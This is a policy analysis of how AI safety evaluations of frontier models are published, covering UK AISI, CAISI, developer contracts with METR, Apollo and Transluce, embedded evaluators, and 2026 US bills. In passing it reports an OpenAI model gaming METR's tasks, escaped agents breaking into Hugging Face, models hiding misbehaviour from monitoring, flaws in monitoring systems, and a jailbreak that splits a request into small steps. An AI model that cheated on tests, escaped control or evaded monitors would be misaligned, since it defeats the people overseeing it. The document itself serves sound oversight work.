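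The most serious objection is selective release, since the institute's own rule allows it. Its 2026 reports on particular models cover hacking and misbehaviour. Its two chemical and biological posts in October covered ways to protect specialised biological models and whether coding agents could rebuild such tools. It published no comparable report on how much a named general-purpose model would help someone make a weapon. The British record therefore supports publishing a great deal about cyber abilities and alignment, but offers little evidence on whether the same is possible for biology, where the content is more hazardous and secret knowledge probably matters more.

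The institute has also had political support. A Conservative government founded it, and it continued to publish under Labour, whereas CAISI's reports on American models ended when the presidency changed hands. Ministers have found its results useful. The Prime Minister saw the December findings before he spoke about the need to keep AI under human control, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute published them the following day. Advance notice is normal for a government body, but it gives ministers a chance to delay a report. The institute's published rules do not prevent such a delay, and no public dispute has yet shown what it would do if a minister asked for one.

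## Independent evaluators and developers, 2023 to 2026: who may publish what

Private organisations, many of them nonprofits, also test unreleased AI models. The secrets they handle mostly belong to the developer, so what they may publish depends on a contract rather than classification rules. They probably have less bargaining power than UK AISI, because a developer can stop working with them without offending a government.

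### What the contracts allow

An engagement usually begins with a nondisclosure agreement, which may let the developer read the draft report. If the developer may only comment, the evaluator can reject its comments, but if the report needs the developer's approval, the developer can block it. The developer may also have the right to redact passages, in which case it matters whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. A waiting period can delay a report until the model is released or the developer has fixed a fault. Whatever the contract's terms, the developer can also withhold its next model from the evaluator, as it could from CAISI.

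*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts that rarely become public. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, surveyed AI companies about their publication arrangements with outside evaluators. One possible answer was that evaluators could publish after a model's release without the company's approval. Companies could choose several answers, because one company might give different evaluators different terms.

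Some evaluators disclose the terms they work under. METR (2026) put a "note on independence" at the top of its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions about risk. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

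This right mattered less for the parts of the report that depended only on information that had since become public, because METR could publish those freely. METR's main test measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure reliable. Other testers could look for the same cheating in the released model.

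METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, which suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR based this conclusion partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared with it, so OpenAI may have had the right to block it, but had little reason to because the conclusion was favourable. The report is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would have treated a damaging conclusion drawn from private records.

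METR defended the review, arguing that developers should be able to share technical details without risking accidental publication. This is reasonable, but OpenAI's legal right went well beyond checking for such accidents. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

A month earlier, METR had tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. The four companies let it test internal models and study non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents would cause harm inside the companies. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say over which non-public evidence to approve for the public report. Each company could therefore receive a full account even if it approved little for publication.

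Evaluators can also set their own limits. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, tells developers about serious flaws before the public if early notice is likely to reduce harm, but remains free to publish. It treats security vulnerabilities much as other security researchers treat software bugs, and reserves this category for problems that have a feasible technical fix. Most problems with a model's behaviour, such as a pattern that makes it unreliable, fall into a separate category. AEF-1, a standard from an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy of this sort. Such a policy bases any delay on the danger and the repair, so a developer cannot extend it merely because it dislikes a finding, although a stricter contract could still remove that protection.

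### Two papers on access and reporting

Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these individual bargains with audits. An auditor would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and standard terms would prevent it from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

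The public version would state how much assurance the audit provides, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. The two upper levels are not yet feasible. Readers who cannot see the evidence would at least know how much the auditor had relied on the company.

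This would help an insurer or a customer more than a researcher. People who use audited accounts rely on the auditor's judgement and don't need to repeat the work. A researcher who wants to improve a test for deception needs the method, the scores and preferably some examples, which a summary may omit. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to an AI system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A developer that can delay a report by a month may therefore be able to make it obsolete before publication.

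The paper's proposal would also create a good deal of work for auditors, and several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all assess AI developers. The paper does not represent those organisations' views. The contributors' interest in the proposal doesn't undermine their account of the contracts, which they are well placed to know about.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with an earlier stage, namely what an evaluator can see. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define this. Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They then describe three levels:

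| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A release with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A model with a step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

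Evaluators have often had little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one company reported that the longest continuous access it had allowed was more than two weeks, and another reported more than three. These figures are maximums, so they don't contradict the complaint that evaluators usually get days.

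Developers have real reasons to limit access. Someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards used in other industries, including nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, rooms where visitors read documents under supervision, and a division of duties so that each person sees only what they need. These safeguards separate people, data and places much as governments do for secret work. Charnock and colleagues think they would probably be enough, but the evidence comes mainly from other industries.

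Their scheme doesn't cover publication, which becomes harder as access improves. An evaluator with AL1 access draws conclusions mostly from a model's answers, which anyone can check once the model is public. An evaluator with AL3 access relies on training records and internal tests that remain private. Under terms like METR's in June, almost all of the second evaluator's conclusions could be vetoed. Deeper access without better publication rights could therefore lead to better evaluations that tell the public less.

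### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, 28 days after METR and OpenAI agreed on terms.

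They were to answer seven questions about matters such as the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. METR had already proposed close equivalents of six in a general plan for investigating incidents, and OpenAI added the seventh. OpenAI also set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

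METR had wanted a much broader inquiry. The Decoder reported that METR had called for researchers to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible and to judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could provide basic facts sooner. The six days on site are consistent with that narrower kind of investigation.

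Within these limits, METR's access was good. It received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their full private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

METR was also able to test whether OpenAI had shown it enough records. An evaluator that can do this has much less need to trust the developer's selection. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 agent records, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out in a draft that this set had gaps, and OpenAI invited it back with a much larger set. METR then took a random sample of 100 messages, tried to find the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the agents in its records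 were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR had secured the right at the outset to describe the general scope and terms of its work. METR could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text did not mention, and it said that OpenAI had not.

The cuts METR described were fairly small. OpenAI removed some figures, such as how long the records were, and part of one agent's name. It also allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers who want to know what happened lose little, but researchers who study how models reason may need the exact words to judge whether an agent was planning something or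 merely repeating its instructions.

OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidential information, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR had made no changes to tone in June. It explained in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive claims.

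This is unusually direct evidence that a developer can influence a report without using its formal powers. METR considered how a harsher report might affect its future access, and nobody had to threaten it. The evidence is limited because METR did not show which sentences it had softened, and some edits for emphasis may have improved the report. Still, evaluators may write more gently about developers they hope to work with again, and readers should consider this when comparing the report with a later one on another company.

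METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report in advance or check its claims, so the shared investigation does not imply that METR endorsed OpenAI's account.

METR and Redwood had accepted stricter terms for another project that overlapped with this one. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and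 this time the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They still told the public in October that they had found serious flaws and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Readers of the summary cannot judge how much is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### Embedded evaluators and the terms of November 2026

METR pointed out in its June report that an outside tester who only queries a model cannot see how the developer trains it or uses it internally. METR feared that models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring, and thought outsiders could not rule this out without deep access to internal systems. An evaluator embedded in the company could look for such hiding.

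In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent embedded evaluators with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Employees can read a great deal of internal material but can usually publish almost none of it, so the comparison with them was helpful on access but not on publication.

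Evaluators and policy researchers soon made proposals about what evaluators should publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommended that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. It also called for a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored the findings.

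OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
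| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |

More is public about these engagements than about earlier ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains what Transluce expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

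Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better than those METR had in August. Apollo will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential information, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a cut affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

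OpenAI can still have confidential evidence for a conclusion removed. The ban on cutting unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because damaging internal records are usually confidential. If OpenAI wanted to remove an embarrassing log, it could truthfully say that the log revealed how its monitoring works. Apollo could then publish its conclusion and tell readers that the evidence was missing, which is better than publishing nothing but leaves them relying on Apollo's reputation.

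Apollo may not publish something an OpenAI employee tells it on the employee's word alone. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring tool had been switched off for a week. To publish this, Apollo must either confirm it independently, perhaps from logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, and a published refusal would attract attention. But the rule also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal, even when the engineer is right.

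The agreement also limits what Apollo can learn. Its access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it agreed that looking bad is not a reason to withhold data. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can suggest others.

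Several researchers objected that this was far less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to do so.

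OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Von Arx has the better argument about the September promise, since real employees can read internal messages and speak to colleagues without permission. But OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of a first attempt. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

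ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also linked the programme to its accord with the White House. The two public reports promised from Apollo go further than the accord's reported milestones. The pilots had only just been announced at the end of November, and their main test will be the first report with a conclusion that OpenAI dislikes.

### How developers report government tests

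Developers report on government tests mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with new models to describe the models' abilities, risks and testing.

OpenAI has disclosed more about these tests since its account of o1, which left out the two governments' results. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reportedly included UK AISI's unflattering finding about simulated attacks, so OpenAI does not report only good news. But two documents from one company cannot show what developers in general leave out.

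The testing of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 gave the public a favourable result from OpenAI and none from the UK government. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test whether that version worked, and concluded that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but the public had to rely on the company's own account.

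This is likely to happen again, because developers often keep fixing safeguards until days before a release. A developer's own testers can examine the final version immediately, while an outside institute may need new access and more time. If the system card gave the version and date of each test, readers could see which results apply to the model they can use. If a government test covers only an earlier version, the developer could say so next to its own figures.

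A developer can also help to keep a tester's secrets. OpenAI has described giving outside testers early versions of models, selected results of its own tests and models with fewer safeguards. Where necessary, it also agreed not to keep any of the testers' data. This gives a government institute's secret questions some protection, though the institute has to trust the company to delete them.

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is an example of a developer separating data, because the company's staff worked from a list of warning signs and did not need all the secret knowledge behind the list. A company researcher who got a clearance to see such knowledge might have to submit later papers to a government agency as well as to the company.

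The same could happen to an independent evaluator. The limits METR and Apollo describe protect a company's secrets, and a developer can waive those limits but not classification. If an evaluator used the same staff for classified work, a single report might need approval from both the developer and an agency, and the agency might not let the evaluator explain what was missing. Apollo's right to describe its redactions would then cover only what OpenAI had cut. An evaluator could avoid this by declining classified work or by giving it to a separate unit whose members do not write the public reports. A separate unit would be difficult for a small organisation. Apollo's team at OpenAI has only six people, and it could spare few of them for work they could never discuss with the rest.

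## Proposals of 2026 for a lasting division, compared

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI runs for four months and binds one company. During 2026, two think tanks, a developer, a news site and several members of Congress proposed or examined arrangements that would last longer. Many were responding to Executive Order 14409 or to the halt in CAISI's reports. The proposals differ mainly on who should test the models, and several hardly address who may publish the results.

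### Which details need to stay secret

In August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not release its framework for testing AI models. In response, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued for targeted secrecy. It accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack. But it sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the test criteria, and it objects that nobody will publish the results.

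Cato argues that government tests should give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, which secret results cannot do. If something went wrong with a model, published results would also help the businesses using it tell whether they had set it up badly or it had a problem nobody could have foreseen. When results are secret, people may attribute an approval to a company's political connections and suspect a similar motive behind a refusal, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

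Cato does not define "criteria" precisely, and the word covers some facts that are safe to publish and some that are not. The public could safely know that testers check whether a model can find new flaws in a web browser, but if the pass mark were public, a developer could aim just below it. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep their attack tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or ability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. Export rules for computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed. A small but dangerous model could fall below a limit based on computing power, but outsiders could see the limit and argue for a better one.

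The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies similar reasoning to trusted partners, the organisations that get a model early. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. A water company could see whether it qualified, and a rival could challenge a choice that looked like a favour. Publishing the criteria would reveal very little to an attacker, but it would not help researchers much, since the partners are mainly firms that run critical infrastructure and may have to sign nondisclosure terms.

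### Who checks the secret tests

The other half of the Federation's plan concerns the classified benchmark. The plan's author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director could both set the standards and judge models against them. She wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the non-profit MITRE.

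The plan is not entirely clear about what these centers would assess. It calls them assessors of evaluation standards but also mentions developers "whose model they would assess". In either case, cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way through a programme called FedRAMP.

The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money, but says the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This addresses the concern about money better than the concern about time, because the executive order gives the government only 30 days with each model. If the centers assessed the benchmark rather than each model, they could do most of their work before a developer handed over a model.

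Liu also argues that the centers would be independent, because their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work and they do not rely on developers for funding. But they rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and an assessor may hesitate to criticise its own sponsor's benchmark. Only a cleared assessor can see the benchmark, however, and even a cautious one could catch a serious mistake.

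The public might never hear about that mistake, because an assessor bound by Lincoln Laboratory's publication terms would need government approval to announce it. The Defense Department could reduce this problem by letting assessors publish a short statement on whether the benchmark measures what it should, without revealing tasks or thresholds.

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a second design, a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would study how to evaluate AI models and develop methods and benchmarks for international standards. It could compete with companies for staff more easily than a government office can. It would probably publish more than a Defense Department center, because other countries would need to read its testing methods to adopt them. Its contract would still need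 to keep reports on particular models confidential.

### A stronger CAISI

OpenAI would rather build up the existing civilian centre, CAISI. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which OpenAI released the day after the executive order, calls for CAISI to become the federal government's main institution for the safety of the most advanced AI. According to passages reproduced on longform.social, the blueprint also calls for large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

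By September OpenAI was asking for compulsory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed rules that would depend on what a model can do and apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He also supported California's SB 813, a bill to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but he would prefer Congress to set the standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information.

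OpenAI has an interest in this proposal, since one set of federal rules is easier to follow than many state ones. But it is also asking the government to regulate OpenAI itself, which makes the proposal more credible. For researchers, much would depend on the security standards. If every assessor needed a clearance, pre-publication review could extend to people who wanted to do only open work. Congress could avoid this by requiring clearances only for staff who handle classified tasks. Lehane doesn't discuss who should need a clearance. Neither his essay nor the June announcement gives CAISI a right to publish when a developer objects.

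CAISI would also need more money and influence. According to Transformer, it has about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year loan, while UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press' figure of $10 million appears to leave out the loan. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to follow CAISI's advice. In June its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted it, but their findings apparently had little effect on the decision.

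The most modest of several remedies Transformer discusses is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June. It would write CAISI's current role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would also give CAISI a legal basis, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

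A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not necessarily protect its reports. The White House's instruction in June left CAISI in place and let it keep testing, so a law that requires only testing would permit the same instruction again. To protect the reports, Congress would have to make publication one of CAISI's duties.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because they worry that Commerce's main task, promoting economic growth, can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has nuclear specialists and supercomputers, which would improve CAISI's tests. But more of the work would involve classified information, and the best evidence might never reach the public. Supporters of a move can reply that a tester without access to classified information may have only weak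 evidence to publish. UK AISI's close ties to GCHQ have not stopped it from reporting on cyber abilities, though it has published much less about weapons. A move to the Energy Department would be less risky for researchers if CAISI had to write an unclassified version of each finding.

### What Congress might require

Of the bills, the Great American AI Act dealt most directly with publication. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main duties. Before releasing a new model, a large developer would have to tell the public which risks it had assessed, what it had found and what it had done in response. Every six months, licensed auditors with full access to the company's records, staff and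 systems would check whether it was following its own safety plan. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

Under this proposal, the developer would publish the results, so a White House instruction to CAISI would not stop publication. The weakness is that the developer would be describing its own results. Auditors could compare the public account with internal records, but perhaps only months later. The disclosure and auditing duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

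The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is probably slightly more than UK AISI receives. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft so that different committees could consider its parts. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish their safety plans and undergo an independent audit every year (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order to stop the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). *11 AI Bills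 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

By November Trahan was revising the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, which include more incident reporting and new disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Two more proposals appeared around the start of December, a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to have advanced models evaluated and to block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

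The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give government testing to the NSA. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks, and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about weapons that only people with clearances understand, but his argument is weaker for many cyber tests, since the public challenges CAISI used in 2024 required no clearance. Hickok had already objected to placing such judgments inside an intelligence agency.

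The best-known bipartisan effort did not produce a bill before the November elections. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. If the government tried to block a model, the developer could go to federal court. Reuters did not report whether the auditors' findings would be public.

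*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said that a committee vote could come only after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress. In November, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that he said he hoped for an agreement in the next Congress. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

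A coalition called for stricter rules in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking the Senate to require "substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations". Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, but President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone takes part, so the Democrats could need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

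### Six questions for each proposal

The table compares the proposals for which enough detail is known. The answers for the bills come from summaries and press reports, so a dash there means only that those sources don't settle the question. For the essays, a dash means that the author gives no clear answer.

| Proposal | Who decides what is secret? | Who may publish? | What if nobody decides? | Can anyone appeal against a refusal? | May staff work on both sides? | Who pays? |
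|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC assessors (Federation of American Scientists) | Cleared federal agencies | NIST publishes the partner criteria | — | — | Probably; the centers already work for the agencies | Mainly the Defense Department, through existing contracts |
| Targeted secrecy (Cato Institute) | The government, but only for details that could help attackers | The government publishes definitions, criteria and results | — | — | — | — |
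| Stronger CAISI (Lehane) | Federal standards would control assessors' access | — | — | — | — | — |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (Transformer) | Officials, as now | CAISI, if its superiors allow it, as now | No report appears, as now | As now | Yes, as now | Congress, up to $20 million |
| Great American AI Act draft (Broadband Breakfast) | — | Developers must disclose risks, results and responses | The developer's duty to disclose still applies | — | — | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire the auditors |
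| American AI Security Act (MeriTalk) | — | — | The developer may release the model | — | — | — |
| Senate talks (Reuters) | — | — | — | Developers could challenge a blocked model in court | — | The government, for its own auditors |

The clearest protections are for developers. The American AI Security Act would let a company release its model if the government missed a deadline, and the Senate negotiators discussed letting a company challenge a block in court. None of these proposals has a known equivalent for an evaluator whose report is held up. Congress could apply a similar deadline to reports, letting an evaluator publish if no official objects within 30 days.

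Hardly any of the proposals deal with shared staff. That is a serious omission for CAISI, whose agreements with developers cover both open and classified testing. A simple rule could, for example, require each project to keep a list of the people who have seen its classified material and let everyone else publish under the ordinary terms.

### One evaluation under three designs

A cyber test can produce one finding that is safe to publish and another that is not. Suppose a model refuses to plan a complete attack but helps when someone splits the request into small, harmless-looking steps. During the same test, it also finds an unpatched flaw in backup software that many hospitals use.

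Testing ends on day 0. The developer needs 14 days to strengthen its safeguards. The software maker needs 60 days to write a repair, and the hospitals need another 30 to install it. Anyone with a right to review the report takes 30 days.

Under the proposal for **one civilian body with a secret annex**, the body warns the developer and the software maker on day 0. It describes the weakness in an open report and puts the software flaw in the annex. Security specialists check how the findings are divided, and the body publishes the open report on day 30 with a note that one finding is missing. On day 90, after the hospitals have installed the repair, it publishes the flaw. Each item in the annex needs a release date. Otherwise, a software flaw that is dangerous for three months might stay secret as long as the identity of an intelligence source.

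The same people write both parts, so secret knowledge could leak into the open report. They might also leave out a harmless detail because it resembles something classified. Defenders of this design can point to UK AISI, which limits access by project and has still published some results quickly. But even with such limits, a tester who has already seen classified material remains subject to pre-publication review.

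**Two separate bodies.** A civilian institute tests the model on public tasks while a security agency uses secret, harder ones. The institute finds the weakness and publishes it on day 14, as soon as the developer has responded, because no security agency must review the report. The agency finds the flaw and tells the software maker, which announces a repair on day 60. The public may never learn that an AI model found the flaw, although that is the best evidence of how capable the model is. If the agency also breaks into foreign networks, it might delay the warning to use the flaw itself.

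The agency could send the institute an unclassified summary but would have little reason to hurry. Two bodies also need two sets of staff and computers. Defenders can reply that a second test is a useful check, as when CAISI's and UK AISI's cyber tests disagreed about how OpenAI's o1 compared with other models.

**An outside assessor.** An independent organisation tests the model under a contract with the developer and a government agency, both of which may review its report. The assessor can publish the weakness on day 30 if they review the report at the same time, or on day 60 if the agency waits for the developer to finish. Under a contract like Apollo's, the assessor could explain what it had to cut and could publish the weakness on day 90.

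| What the public learns | Civilian body with an annex | Two separate bodies | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness in the safeguards | Day 30 | Day 14, if the open test finds it | Day 30 or 60 |
| That something has been withheld | Day 30 | Possibly never | Day 30 or 60, if the contract allows it |
| That the software had a flaw | Day 60, from its maker | Day 60, from its maker | Day 60, from its maker |
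| That the model found the flaw | Day 90 | Possibly never | Day 90 |

Two separate bodies would publish the general weakness first, which suits researchers who want to study it in other models. The civilian body with an annex would eventually publish the fuller account, and its result is easier to interpret because readers learn on day 30 that the report is incomplete.

This order could change if a White House official told federal testers on day 10 to stop publishing. The civilian body would then publish neither finding. Dividing the work between two bodies would not help if both belonged to the executive branch, just as CAISI's separation from the NSA did not protect its reports in June. An outside assessor could keep publishing if its contract let it do so without the agency's consent, but an FFRDC that needed its sponsor's approval could not. An assessor that got its money and access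 only from the developer would avoid the White House's control but depend more on the company.

Officials have a fair reason to want some power to stop a report. They may notice at the last moment that a sentence exposes an intelligence source, and a law cannot list every such case in advance. Congress could allow for this by letting a named official delay a report for a limited time and requiring that official to send written reasons to the relevant committees. Tech Policy Press describes a bill with a similar safeguard, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

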